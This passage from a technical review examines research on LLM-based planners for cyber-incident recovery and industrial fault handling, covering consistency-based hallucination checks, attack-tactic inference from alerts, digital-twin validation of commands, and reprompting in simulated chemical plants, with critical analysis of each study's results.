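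Retrying also weakens the guarantee, because the planner keeps trying until a set of candidates passes. Suppose the LLM's assessment of an incident is so wrong that it always favors a useless action, and the feedback doesn't help. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts will pass about 40% of the time. The feedback also changes the prompt, so later attempts may no longer resemble the calibration cases. Hammar and colleagues suggest that a person can stop the process if it hasn't settled within roughly two to ten rounds. This limits the risk but leaves the operator without a recommendation on a hard incident.

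### How fast feedback should help

A second result concerns whether feedback eventually leads the LLM to a good action. It uses the idea of regret, which here means the total recovery time lost over K rounds by choosing the LLM's actions instead of the best one. Under two assumptions,

regret ≤ C√(|A| × K × ln K)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. The bound grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. It shrinks slowly, though. With C = 1 and ten possible actions, the values that Hammar and colleagues use for their plot, the bound allows an average loss of 1.6 steps per round after 8 rounds, 1.2 after 20 and 0.26 after 1,000. Nobody would wait for a thousand rounds during an incident. The measured regret did better and leveled off after about eight.

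The first assumption is that the LLM chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. This would make the LLM equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard method of learning by trial and error, and the bound follows from known results about that method. The second assumption is that the feedback is a number that, on average, equals the recovery time the action saves. Neither assumption describes the experiment well, because the feedback was text and an LLM that chose actions with exactly the right probabilities would have much less need for a hallucination check.

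Hammar and colleagues also conclude that, if there is a single best action, all the candidates will eventually be that action and so be consistent. Consistency doesn't show that an action is the best one, however, because three copies of a bad action are just as consistent.

### Tests on recorded incidents

The test used the same 25 incidents and fine-tuned model as before. The new planner's recoveries took 12.02 actions on average, about 11% fewer than the original planner's 13.46 and 26% fewer than the 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three larger LLMs. Its recoveries were about 30% shorter than o3's, and they were the shortest on all four datasets. The difference between o3 and DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. Each result is an average of five runs with different random seeds.

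When Hammar and colleagues removed both lookahead and in-context learning, the average number of actions rose from 12 to 21. Removing abstention raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 6%. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary, which is unsurprising given the strict threshold.

The 2% rate is higher than one might expect from the guarantee. If 6% of choices are hallucinated and the rule accepts 5% of those, only about 0.3% of first attempts would produce an accepted hallucination. The difference could come from retries on incidents that the LLM keeps misreading, or from test incidents that differ from the calibration examples.

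A bigger concern is that some of the planner's lead over the three larger LLMs may come from feedback, which they apparently didn't receive. Hammar and colleagues propose a digital twin as the source of feedback, but they report no runs in one for this test. The planner's LLM instead received a written explanation of why its action was effective or ineffective, which can reveal far more than a twin would. For example, a twin might show that a suspicious connection is still open after a patch, and the LLM would have to work out why. A note that the server doesn't run the patched program explains the mistake directly. Giving every model the same feedback would make the comparison fairer.

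### When a model repeats its mistakes

In the table above, a threshold of 0.9 let through 60% of useful actions and 5% of hallucinated ones. If the LLM's mistakes were as stable as its correct answers, 60% of the hallucinated actions would pass too. The planner would then accept 48 useful actions and 12 hallucinated ones, so one in five accepted actions would be wrong, the same share as with no check. It would also abstain 40 times, which would help only if the feedback were useful.

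Studies of question answering have found many errors that LLMs make repeatedly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that an LLM repeated in its default answer and in all 15 further samples. It tested a detector that measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made fewer varying errors but as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

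*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement among a model's samples was positively but weakly related to correctness in every comparison of GPT-4.1 models on science and mathematics questions. Agreement was least informative for the full GPT-4.1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of this model's 50 samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but they could still repeat the same wrong answer across samples.

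Drawing more samples may not solve this, because if a model tends toward one wrong answer, more samples only make that answer's majority clearer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers would arise from this tendency alone. It accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on the multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on the mathematics questions. In five open-weight models, it accounted for nearly all of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement provides some degree of evidence for an answer but does not certify it.

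The calibration cases in the planner study are more direct evidence than exam questions, which are quite different from incident plans. In those cases, at most four in 100 hallucinated choices had a consistency above 0.9, so the LLM's predictions usually disagreed at least somewhat when it made a mistake. This supports the method, but less strongly than it might appear, because the threshold is so strict that predictions differing by a single step fail it. The calibration cases also can't show how the LLM would behave in an unfamiliar attack, where it seems most likely to misread the situation the same way each time.

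A second LLM could help, since it may make different mistakes, but its opinion counts for less than a truly independent one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B, a close relative of the planner's model, repeated an error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLMs used as judges. The ten together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies.

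### Guessing the attack from its alerts

The alerts from the attacked network are a better check in one respect, because they don't come from an LLM. Gao and colleagues use them to test the agent's guess about the attacker's tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The tactic names come from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. The guess matters because the same action can have different results in different attacks. Resetting a password stops an intruder who stole it, but does little against one who got in through a software flaw.

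The agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of plausible tactics, which a larger model such as GPT-5.2 can supply.
2. For each tactic, the 14-billion-parameter model predicts what types of alert the intrusion detection system should produce, and with what priority.
3. The agent calculates the precision of each prediction, which is the share of predicted alerts that appear in the log. A tactic needs a precision above 0.6. If none qualifies, the agent revises its guess before it plans anything.
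4. It runs a lookahead similar to the original planner's, assuming that the guess is right, and carries out the best action.
5. It compares the alerts that follow with those it predicted. If they differ significantly, GPT-5.2 receives both lists and picks a more likely tactic, and the agent plans again.

Suppose the agent guesses that an attacker is trying to knock a server offline. It predicts four kinds of alert, but only one is in the log, so the precision is 0.25 and the agent drops the guess. It then considers data theft and predicts three kinds of alert, two of which are in the log. The precision is now 0.67, which is high enough for the agent to start planning.

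Comparing the predicted alerts with the log can expose a mistake that the LLM would make every time, which a consistency check cannot do. But precision ignores alerts that the guess fails to explain. If the model predicts only one very common alert for a tactic, that tactic scores 1 when the alert appears, even if the log contains twenty other kinds. Gao and colleagues also calculate the share of observed alerts that the model predicted, but the 0.6 threshold applies to precision. GPT-5.2 must also choose its revision from a fixed list of tactics, so it cannot identify an attack whose tactic is not on the list.

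The model's alert predictions had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.88 for the four most common combinations of attack tactics, but only 0.57 for normal activity, because false alarms follow no clear pattern. On a network with many false alarms, the agent might abandon a correct guess because of alerts unrelated to the attack.

### What revising the guess achieved

Gao and colleagues used the same four datasets and step count as before, and counted actions that did not lead to recovery as 20 steps. Their agent averaged 10.3 steps, and 3% of its recoveries failed. They report that it was up to 23% faster than frontier LLMs, but 23% is the difference from the original planner, which averaged 13.46 steps. The agent's recoveries were 36% shorter than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 40% shorter than o3's.

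These comparisons are uncertain because Gao and colleagues probably copied the averages for the original planner and the three larger LLMs from the earlier paper instead of running the models again. The averages match to the second decimal place. GPT-5.2 judged the new agent's actions against the reference answers. If the earlier actions had a different judge, more generous grading of the new agent could explain some of the gap. For the same reason, 10.3 against 12.02 is not good evidence that the new agent beats the abstaining planner.

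The ablation is more informative, since it compares versions of the same agent. The average rose from 10.3 to 12.62 without the revision step, to 16.2 without planning, and to 20.87 without fine-tuning. Revising the guess therefore shortened recoveries by about 18%. Gao and colleagues suspect that the benefit was modest because most of the test plans had only about five actions, which left little time for a wrong guess to do damage. However, GPT-5.2 both revised the guesses and graded the results. If it was wrong about an attack, it could steer the agent toward the wrong plan and then grade that plan as correct. Using human graders, or at least a different model, would reduce this risk.

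The observed alerts came from recorded logs, not a digital twin, so they could not change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent blocks the attacker's address, the log still contains the alerts that followed in the original attack, when nobody blocked it. The test can therefore show whether a guess fits past alerts, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would notice that its own action had failed.

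### Replaying the suspected attack

Two papers from August 2026 also address wrong guesses about the attack. In their multiscale planning system, Gao and colleagues ask the LLM for ten assessments of the attack and keep the tactics that appear in more than half of them. This removes occasional mistakes but keeps any that the model makes most of the time. The model recognized common tactics well, with an F1 score of 0.96 for running malicious code, but scored only 0.46 for privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains extra permissions. Gao and colleagues list wrong guesses about the attack as an open limitation.

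Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, test an LLM's guess about an attack by replaying the suspected attack on an emulated copy of the network. Their system compares the effects with those of the real incident, including which machines the attack reached and which alerts it set off. If they differ, the LLM gets a list of the discrepancies and one chance to revise its guess. The replay shows how a network reacts to the suspected attack, which a recorded log cannot do, although the "real" incidents in this study were also attacks on a test network.

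The researchers generated 20 guesses for each of three attacks. In the medium-difficulty attack, the LLM initially identified a privilege escalation step in 15% of its guesses, and the replay raised this to 65%. The average across all steps in that attack rose from 76% to 87%. In the attack by the least skilled intruder, which relied mostly on guessing passwords, the average rose from 50% to 60%. The LLM had already identified every step of the most advanced attack before the replay.

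Replay helped, but the LLM still missed 40% of the steps in the least advanced attack. If a missed step involved a password, the recovery plan could leave that password unchanged, and the intruder could use it to get back in.

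## Planning with a digital twin of a computer network

When an attacker has broken into several servers, the defenders have to decide which one to recover first and how to recover it. The planners described so far treat an incident as one job with six stages, so they don't choose which server to recover first. In Gao and colleagues' multiscale planning system from August 2026, a conventional search program makes that choice, and a fine-tuned LLM writes the recovery commands for one server at a time. A digital twin of the network tests the commands before anyone uses them on the real machines.

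The system recovered a small test network much more often than larger LLMs did. However, the researchers measured success inside the same digital twin that had checked the commands. Nobody has published a test of the planner on industrial or power equipment.

### Choosing the first server

The planner tracks two levels of state. The global state records whether each server is safe or compromised, and the local state records which of the six recovery stages each server has completed. A compromised server counts as safe only after all six. Separating the levels makes the search much smaller, because five servers have about a billion possible combinations of completed stages (2³⁰) but only 32 combinations of safe and compromised.

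The planner uses an attack graph, a map of the ways an attack could spread, to predict how the global state will change. Each point is a server, and each arrow is a step the attacker could take from one server to another, with a probability attached. Servers also have priority weights, which add up to 1 and can change during the recovery. A server that links two compromised parts of the network gets a high weight because recovering it could stop the attack from spreading further. Gao and colleagues give no formula for deriving the weights from the graph, so an operator would have to decide how to set them.

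While one server is under repair the others have to wait, and the planner charges a delay cost for this:

delay cost = λ × (sum of weight × place in the queue, over the waiting servers) × repair time

λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much waiting matters compared with working time.

Suppose an attacker controls a login server and a file server, while a web server is still clean. The login server connects to both other servers, but the file server cannot reach the web server. Each repair takes 10 minutes and begins by disconnecting the server, so a server under repair cannot attack anything. The login server has a weight of 0.6, the file server has a weight of 0.4, and λ is 1.

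- **Login server first:** The file server waits in second place, which costs 0.4 × 2 × 10 = 8. Nothing waits after that, so the total is 8.
- **File server first:** The login server waits, which costs 0.6 × 2 × 10 = 12. During those 10 minutes, it has a 60% chance of infecting the web server. If it does, the web server must wait while the operator repairs the login server, which costs another 0.4 × 2 × 10 = 8. The average total is 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 16.8.

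The planner starts with the login server, the most connected of the three. If the attack could not spread, the totals would be 8 and 12, so protecting the web server accounts for a little over half of the advantage.

### Simulating the spread and testing the commands

A recovery runs as follows:

1. The LLM guesses the attacker's techniques from the alerts and logs.
2. The system finds out from the twin which servers can reach each other, and repeatedly tries the guessed techniques along each connection. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, for example, that arrow in the attack graph gets a probability of 60%.
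3. The search program simulates the spread of the attack under different recovery orders and picks the order with the lowest average delay cost.
4. For the first server in that order, the LLM proposes several actions and continues each one into a complete recovery. The twin runs the commands. A command that fails gets an infinite cost, and a command that works costs the time it took.
5. The twin carries out the best action, the LLM updates its belief about the state, and step 4 repeats until the server is safe. The search program then chooses the next server.

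Step 3 is a simulation and step 4 is an emulation, and the main reason to use both is speed. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform that trains security software in simulation and then tests it on digital twins. A single attack or defensive change can take several minutes in a twin but only milliseconds in the simulator. A thousand rollouts of five steps each would take about a week at two minutes per step, and five seconds at a millisecond per step. Even a fast simulator cannot try every order on a large network. Five servers have 120 possible orders and 33 have more than 10³⁶, so the planner compares only rearrangements of its previous order.

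The simulator is fast because it omits many details of a real network. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated network defense, simulators of this kind leave out dependencies between parts of an operating system, commands that fail unpredictably, and noise in network traffic.

### Five servers and three attacks

Gao and colleagues built their test network from software containers, isolated packages that each behave like a separate machine. It had five servers, a client machine that launched the attacks, and a gateway that recorded alerts. The servers offered remote login, file sharing and three kinds of web service, all with known weaknesses. The first attack compromised three servers, mainly through weak passwords and badly protected files. The second compromised four, and the third compromised all five. Each attack used a different server as a base for reaching the others.

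The researchers compared their system with four frontier models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two earlier methods. The earlier methods were IRCopilot, which divides the work among several LLM roles modeled on a response team, and the original planner by Hammar and colleagues. In the main comparison, every system received the same recovery order, so the test measured how well each one recovered individual servers. Each result is an average of 50 runs.

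The new system fully recovered the network in around 90% of runs, compared with less than 75% for each of the frontier models and between 50% and 65% for the two earlier methods. Its commands also took 15.1% less time to run than those of the frontier models. That figure excludes planning, the LLM's computing time and the tests in the twin, so the whole recovery was not necessarily faster.

Gao and colleagues also report a 33.6% increase in the recovery rate over the frontier models, but don't say whether this is relative or in percentage points. A relative increase would put the frontier average at about 67% (90/1.336 ≈ 67). An increase of 33.6 points would put it at about 56%, no better than the two earlier methods, yet the paper describes the frontier models' results separately and gives them a higher upper limit. The increase is therefore more likely to be relative, which makes it about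 23 points.

### How much the twin contributes

Gao and colleagues credit the higher recovery rate to checking commands in the twin. They treat the two earlier methods as ablations because the original planner uses rollouts without a twin and IRCopilot does not use rollouts. With the same recovery order, the original planner's recovery rate was roughly 25 to 40 points lower than the new system's. This gap is the best available estimate of the twin's contribution, but the two systems may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would remove only the twin from the new system, or give the twin to a frontier model.

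Another of their results suggests why checking could matter. On 150 recorded incidents, OpenAI's Codex judged the fine-tuned LLM's proposed action to be as effective as the reference answer 85% of the time. If a server needs six actions and each has an 85% chance of working, all six will work only about 39% of the time. Testing two candidates at each step and keeping one that works would raise this to about 88% if the candidates fail independently. As with the earlier planners, they probably don't, so the real benefit would be smaller.

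The evaluation also favors the twin because the researchers ran every test in it, so a command that had passed the check was very likely to work in the final test. A copy of a real network would differ from the original in places, perhaps because of a forgotten software update or a recently changed firewall rule. Some commands would then pass in the copy but fail on the network, so real copies will help less than the perfect copy used in the experiment.

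The benefit of choosing a good recovery order is also hard to isolate. In a second comparison, the two earlier methods had to choose their own order, and the new system's average execution time was 57.8% shorter than the original planner's and 53.9% shorter than IRCopilot's. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence for their search program, but the earlier methods still lacked the digital twin. In the third attack, all five servers were already compromised, so there were no clean servers that a good order could protect.

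### What the planner assumes

The planner treats the condition of each server as independent of the others, which simplifies the calculation but fits poorly with attacks that spread between servers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a login server and a file server are both compromised and a 50% chance that both are clean. The planner records a 50% chance of compromise for each server and samples them separately. Half of its rollouts then start from an impossible state, with one server compromised and the other clean.

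The test results show how such errors add up. In the first attack, the LLM gave each of the two clean servers only a 58% chance of being safe and each of the three compromised servers at least a 92% chance of being compromised. Multiplying the five probabilities, as independence requires, gives the true state of the whole network only a 28% chance, so nearly three-quarters of the simulated futures would have started from the wrong network state. The chances for the second and third attacks are 70% and 47%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the LLM put most of its probability on the true state, which holds for each server separately but not for the whole network in the first and third attacks.

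The attack graph can also be wrong because it depends on the LLM's guess about the attacker. If the LLM misses a technique, the twin never tests it, and the graph may lack an arrow that the real attacker can use. In the three-server example, suppose the route to the web server actually runs through the file server. The file server should then have the higher weight, which swaps the two totals and means the planner has chosen the worse order. The probabilities are another source of error, because trying a technique in the twin shows how often it works but not how likely the attacker is to try it.

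Hammar proves a limit on how far a wrong model can throw off a prediction:

error in predicted total reward ≤ αγβ / (1 − γ)²

α (alpha) is the largest total difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. β (beta) is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and γ (gamma) is a discount that makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, as in Hammar's experiments, and β = 1, an α of just 0.01 allows an error of 99. Since the total reward cannot exceed 100, the guarantee is almost empty.

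Hammar's experiments were more encouraging. Defense strategies trained in simulations that assumed the wrong chance of a successful attack worked nearly as well in the twin as those trained with the correct figure, even though the simulations predicted their performance inaccurately. A planner can apparently rank its options correctly even when its estimates of recovery time are wrong. But this experiment varied only one probability, and an attack route missing from the graph is a more serious error.

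The defenders also need a copy of the network soon after the attack. Gao and colleagues suggest taking snapshots of the affected machines if they run in a cloud. Hammar ran twins of 31 and 64 machines on a single large server, and the platform builds them automatically from a file listing the machines, services and connections. An organization could probably prepare a twin in advance if it has an accurate list, but it would struggle to build one in time if it had to work out what is on its network during an attack.

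### A larger network and a simpler planner

Later in August, Gao and colleagues tested the revised system that replays the suspected attack to correct the LLM's guess, using an emulated company network with 33 components. It succeeded in 86–90% of trials, compared with 55–72% for three frontier models. The average gain was about 24 percentage points, close to the earlier result if that result is read as a relative gain. The table compares the system with GPT-5.5, the quickest planner of the three models.

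| Attacker | System | Planning time | Time to run commands | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Revised system | 80 min | 44 s | 90% |
| Novice | GPT-5.5 | 29 min | 67 s | 72% |
| Experienced | Revised system | 103 min | 138 s | 88% |
| Experienced | GPT-5.5 | 71 min | 143 s | 66% |
| Expert | Revised system | 107 min | 144 s | 86% |
| Expert | GPT-5.5 | 77 min | 149 s | 59% |

Planning takes far longer than running the commands. Against the novice attacker, the revised system took 51 minutes longer than GPT-5.5 to plan and 23 seconds less to run the commands. Its higher success rate is a much better reason to use it than the time saved in execution.

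The revised planner uses neither the attack graph nor the priority weights, so the larger test is not evidence for either. The planner assumes that clean servers stay clean, and its penalty for delay is the repair time multiplied by the number of other compromised servers. In the three-server example, one server waits for 10 minutes whichever order the operator chooses, so both orders receive the same penalty. When repair times differ, the penalty is lowest if the quickest repairs come first, even if a slower one would cut off the attacker.

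The revised system also has a weakness in its checks, because an LLM writes both the recovery commands and the commands that verify them. Suppose an intruder has created two hidden accounts and the LLM has detected only one. It could write a command to delete that account and a test to confirm the deletion. The test would pass in the twin because it checks only for that account, and the intruder could still log in through the other. Gao and colleagues count a trial as successful if the recovery reaches its final state and the commands pass validation, so a lenient test could inflate the success rate.

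### Industrial and power networks

As of early December 2026, neither Gao's group nor Hammar has reported testing this planner on an industrial or power network. Hammar lists cyber-physical systems as future work and, for safety and operational reasons, has not tried the learned strategies on a live computer network either. Three other projects from 2026 address parts of the problem of extending such planning to physical equipment.

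The closest equivalent for power grids is *RESILAGENT* (2026), a design whose digital twin tracks a grid's layout, loads, generation and protection settings. The design uses the twin to assess how the grid would cope with losing any single component, and an LLM writes a response playbook for a person to approve. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* tested LLM agents on simulated control networks for small nuclear reactors. The test criteria included finding a vulnerability, citing the right part of a security standard and refusing unsafe requests. Agents using Claude Opus 4.1 met all the criteria in 96% of sessions with one reactor and 91% of sessions with three. The agents also recommended repairs, but the scores did not depend on whether those repairs would work.

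*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking a network action against a physical process, but it does not use an LLM and aims to prevent attacks rather than recover from them. It keeps changing a plant's network addresses so that intruders cannot map the network. A badly timed change can delay commands to pumps and valves, so a learned model of the plant predicts the effect on tank levels and water acidity and blocks any change that would push them outside their limits. In 50 runs based on a water-treatment testbed, BALLAST had no safety violations, compared with five for the most similar earlier method. With so few runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

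A twin for industrial recovery would need a similar model of the physical process. *Digital Twin-Enhanced Incident Response for Cyber-Physical Systems* says that responders need knowledge of that process as well as security, and help from people outside security. The review *Large Language Models for Recovery Plan Generation in Internet-Connected Critical Infrastructures* (2026) adds that industrial sites often have old equipment, incomplete inventories and little logging, which make an accurate copy harder to build. It also warns that a secure action may be unsafe.

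For example, suppose malware has infected the controller of a water tank, and the LLM proposes restarting it with clean software. A twin of the computer network would show that the restart works and the malware is gone, but not that the inlet valve stays open during the restart and the tank overflows. Operators cannot undo the flooding of the pump room the way the planner can reset its copy of the controller and try another command.

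## Fault recovery in a simulated mixing plant and chemical reactor

A planner needs a simulation of the tank as well as the computers to predict an overflow like this one. Vyas and colleagues include a simulation of the physical process, called a digital twin, in their framework for process plants. An LLM proposes a recovery action, the digital twin simulates how levels, temperatures and flows would respond, and fixed rules decide whether the plant may carry out the action. If no proposal passes within a set number of attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

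Researchers tested two small LLMs on a simulated mixing plant and a simulated chemical reactor. The better one succeeded in every mixing plant run and in 28 of 30 reactor runs. However, the researchers had modeled all the faults in advance, and the software told the LLM which one had occurred.

### Earlier versions

Reprompting means sending a rejected proposal back to the LLM with the reasons for rejection. In an early test on a simple control task, reprompting raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 60% to 85%, according to *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024).

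*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) then tested whether LLMs could hold two small laboratory heaters at a target average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 was off by 1.03 degrees on average, compared with 0.76 for a standard automatic controller. LLMs were also poor at predicting temperatures. In one example, the temperature should have risen by about half a degree over 27 seconds, but the LLM predicted a rise of almost four degrees. This is a good reason to take predictions from a physics simulator instead.

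*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated mixing plant with a clogged pipe. The LLM had to detect the clog from the sensor readings and raise the pump's power. GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions with only one reprompt when given a plain-text description of the plant, but missed three pump actions when given the plant's simulation code instead. A serious weakness of the 2025 version was that when it ran out of reprompts, it sent the last proposal to the simulated plant even though the check had rejected it. The 2026 framework hands over to the safety system instead.

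### Six agents

The framework divides an operator's work among six software agents, most of which are ordinary programs.

| Agent | Task | Uses an LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Compares sensor readings with normal operation and reports the type of fault | No |
| Planning | Chooses which operating state the plant should move to | Yes |
| Action | Chooses the pumps and valves to switch on, or new targets for the controllers | Yes |
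| Simulation | Runs the proposal on the digital twin with the fault included | No |
| Validation | Compares the simulated result with the plant's limits | Almost entirely fixed rules |
| Reprompting | Turns a failed check into feedback for the planning or action agent | Only if no prewritten feedback fits |

The validation agent checks whether the plant reaches an acceptable state, how long this takes, and whether temperatures and levels stay within their limits on the way. It also checks that no valve has to move faster than it can, and that the action complies with the interlocks, automatic rules that block dangerous operations.

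Conventional controllers keep adjusting the valves and pumps, and the LLM never controls the plant directly. If no proposal passes in time, the safety system can shut the plant down or call for an operator.

### The knowledge graph

An LLM's training may cover chemical plants in general, but not which pump bypasses which pipe in a particular plant. Vyas and colleagues store this information in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. In the mixing plant, for example, the graph might link a clogged pipe to the main emptying route, that route to an alternative, and the alternative to the bypass pump and its valves. Prewritten queries follow these links and put the relevant part of the graph into the prompt. An ordinary text search could miss the connection if the pipe, the route and the pump appear in different documents.

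Someone has to build the graph for each plant from its piping diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main burden of deployment. Software can extract some of the information from documents, but people still have to review anything that affects safety.

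### From fouling to a lower inflow

The simulated reactor is a stirred tank in which a chemical reaction releases heat. Three controllers hold its temperature, liquid level and inflow at their targets by adjusting a cooling valve, an outlet pump and an inlet valve. The LLM can propose new values for these three targets.

Fouling is a build-up of deposits that slows the flow of heat into the cooling jacket. In the simulation, the temperature controller compensates by opening the cooling valve further until the valve reaches its limit. The temperature keeps rising and passes the normal safety threshold. The monitoring agent recognizes fouling from the abnormal readings and starts the recovery.

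An LLM might respond to an overheating reactor by lowering the temperature setpoint. The simulation would show the reactor still overheating, because the controller can't open the cooling valve any further.

The effective response is to reduce the heat that the reaction produces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reaction releases 100 kilowatts at full inflow and fouling has cut the jacket's maximum heat removal from 130 kilowatts to 80. Heat then builds up in the reactor at 20 kilowatts. If the heat released is proportional to the inflow, cutting the inflow by a quarter lowers the heat released to 75 kilowatts, which the jacket can remove.

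In the run that Vyas and colleagues describe, the accepted proposal lowered the inflow target, and the temperature came back under control. The deposits were still there, so the reactor made less product than before. The LLM's decision was to give up some production to keep the reactor running.

### Results for both plants

The mixing plant fills three tanks in turn and empties them into a fourth, through either a main pump or a bypass pump. The researchers modeled it on a laboratory plant in Hamburg but ran the tests in software. They tested each fault ten times with each of two small models from before mid-2025, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how many runs in each set of ten succeeded.

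| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Main pump failed | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing | Main pump weakened | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing | Clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Reactor | Fouling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Outlet pump weakened | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

Vyas and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs on the mixing plant and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60. Five faults with ten runs each make only 50, so the totals include ten other runs, all successful. These are probably the fault-free trials they ran beforehand. Without them, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50 runs, or 82% instead of 85%.

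In the reactor, the totals were 28 out of 30 for GPT-4.1-mini and 23 out of 30 for GPT-4o-mini. The models differed most clearly on the stuck cooling valve, where a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if they were equally good. GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two reprompts to find safe targets for this fault, while GPT-4o-mini mostly used up its limit of five without finding any.

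When the LLM ran out of attempts, a fixed control policy took over, and the researchers counted the run as a failure even if the reactor kept operating. The success rate therefore measures how often the LLM found an acceptable answer, not how often the whole system kept the reactor safe.

### Extra pumps and wrong routes

GPT-4o-mini issued all 895 commands required to switch on pumps and valves in the mixing plant, but it also switched on equipment that should have stayed off.

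With the weakened main pump, it correctly planned to use the bypass, but then switched on the main pump as well. Of its 184 commands to switch something on in this scenario, 71 were wrong. Vyas and colleagues think the action agent reconsidered the fault after the planning agent had already dealt with it. With the faulty sensor, about a third of the plans wrongly used the bypass even though the main route still worked, and the action agent carried out these plans exactly.

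The lack of omissions suggests that the knowledge graph helped. In the 2025 test without one, GPT-4o-mini missed two or three of the 15 expected actions, depending on the format of the plant description. But the two tests used different tasks, and the researchers did not test the 2026 framework without its graph.

To prevent the extra commands, Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting the action agent to the equipment listed for the planned state. But if the graph already lists the right equipment, an ordinary program could look it up without an LLM. The planning step is nearly as simple, because four of the five faults call for the bypass and the fifth, a faulty sensor, calls for the main route. Five rules would therefore cover the whole test. Vyas and colleagues say in their tutorial that an LLM is the wrong tool for problems that amount to a lookup.

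The reactor is a better test of an LLM's usefulness because its three targets affect one another and have to be balanced. An optimization program with the same simulator could also search for safe reactor targets, but the study did not compare the LLM with one.

### Why reprompting sometimes fails

GPT-4o-mini relied heavily on reprompting. The published recovery rates imply that about 45 of its 50 fault runs in the mixing plant needed at least one correction, and that 36 of these succeeded. Among the runs that needed correction, all those with a failed pump, a clogged pipe or a leak succeeded, but only four of nine with the weakened pump and two of six with the faulty sensor did. For the reactor, some of the published recovery rates conflict with the success counts, but the figures for the stuck cooling valve are consistent. GPT-4o-mini handled that fault correctly on the first attempt in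 four runs, and reprompting did not fix any of the others.

Feedback identifies which limit a proposal broke, but the LLM still has to work out what to change. If the simulated reactor overheats, for example, the LLM could lower either the temperature target or the inflow. If the cooling valve is stuck, lowering the temperature target makes little difference, so an LLM that keeps trying it will fail every time. Vyas and colleagues conclude that reprompting corrects occasional mistakes but can't make up for a model that doesn't understand where the fault is. The software had already named the fault, so GPT-4o-mini probably struggled to work out how it affected the available actions.

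Small models can also ignore feedback. In the 2025 study by Vyas and Mercangöz, LLMs had to find a permitted route through a map of operating states. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, often returned to routes it had been told to avoid. On the largest maps, it found a valid route within five reprompts only 30% of the time. GPT-4o always found one, usually on its first attempt.

The tutorial recommends feedback that names the violated limit, the size of the violation and the equipment involved. It also recommends ending the process when the same kind of failure keeps happening, rather than after a fixed number of attempts. This would trigger the fallback sooner when the LLM is stuck and give the LLM more attempts when its proposals are improving.

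### Different checks on a larger plant

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared several ways of checking an LLM's proposals. They simulated a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column, then tested it with one to three faults at a time. With no intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios, nearly always because a protective system shut it down.

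The five configurations were:

- no check beyond whether the command was valid;
- a judge, which was a second call to the same LLM;
- a 30-minute simulation on an exact copy of the plant;
- rules about evidence, authority and operating procedures;
- the same rules followed by a simulation.

The rules require the LLM to cite trusted plant data and show that it followed the right procedure, but they don't predict what its action will do. *ADMITBench* (2026), a report on this kind of rule check, cautions that its results are not approval for use in a real plant.

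This table gives the number of scenarios in which the plant stopped. In the "repeated" column, the LLM could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other two columns, it acted once for each fault and again only after a serious new alarm or pump failure.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| LLM judge | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
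| Rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
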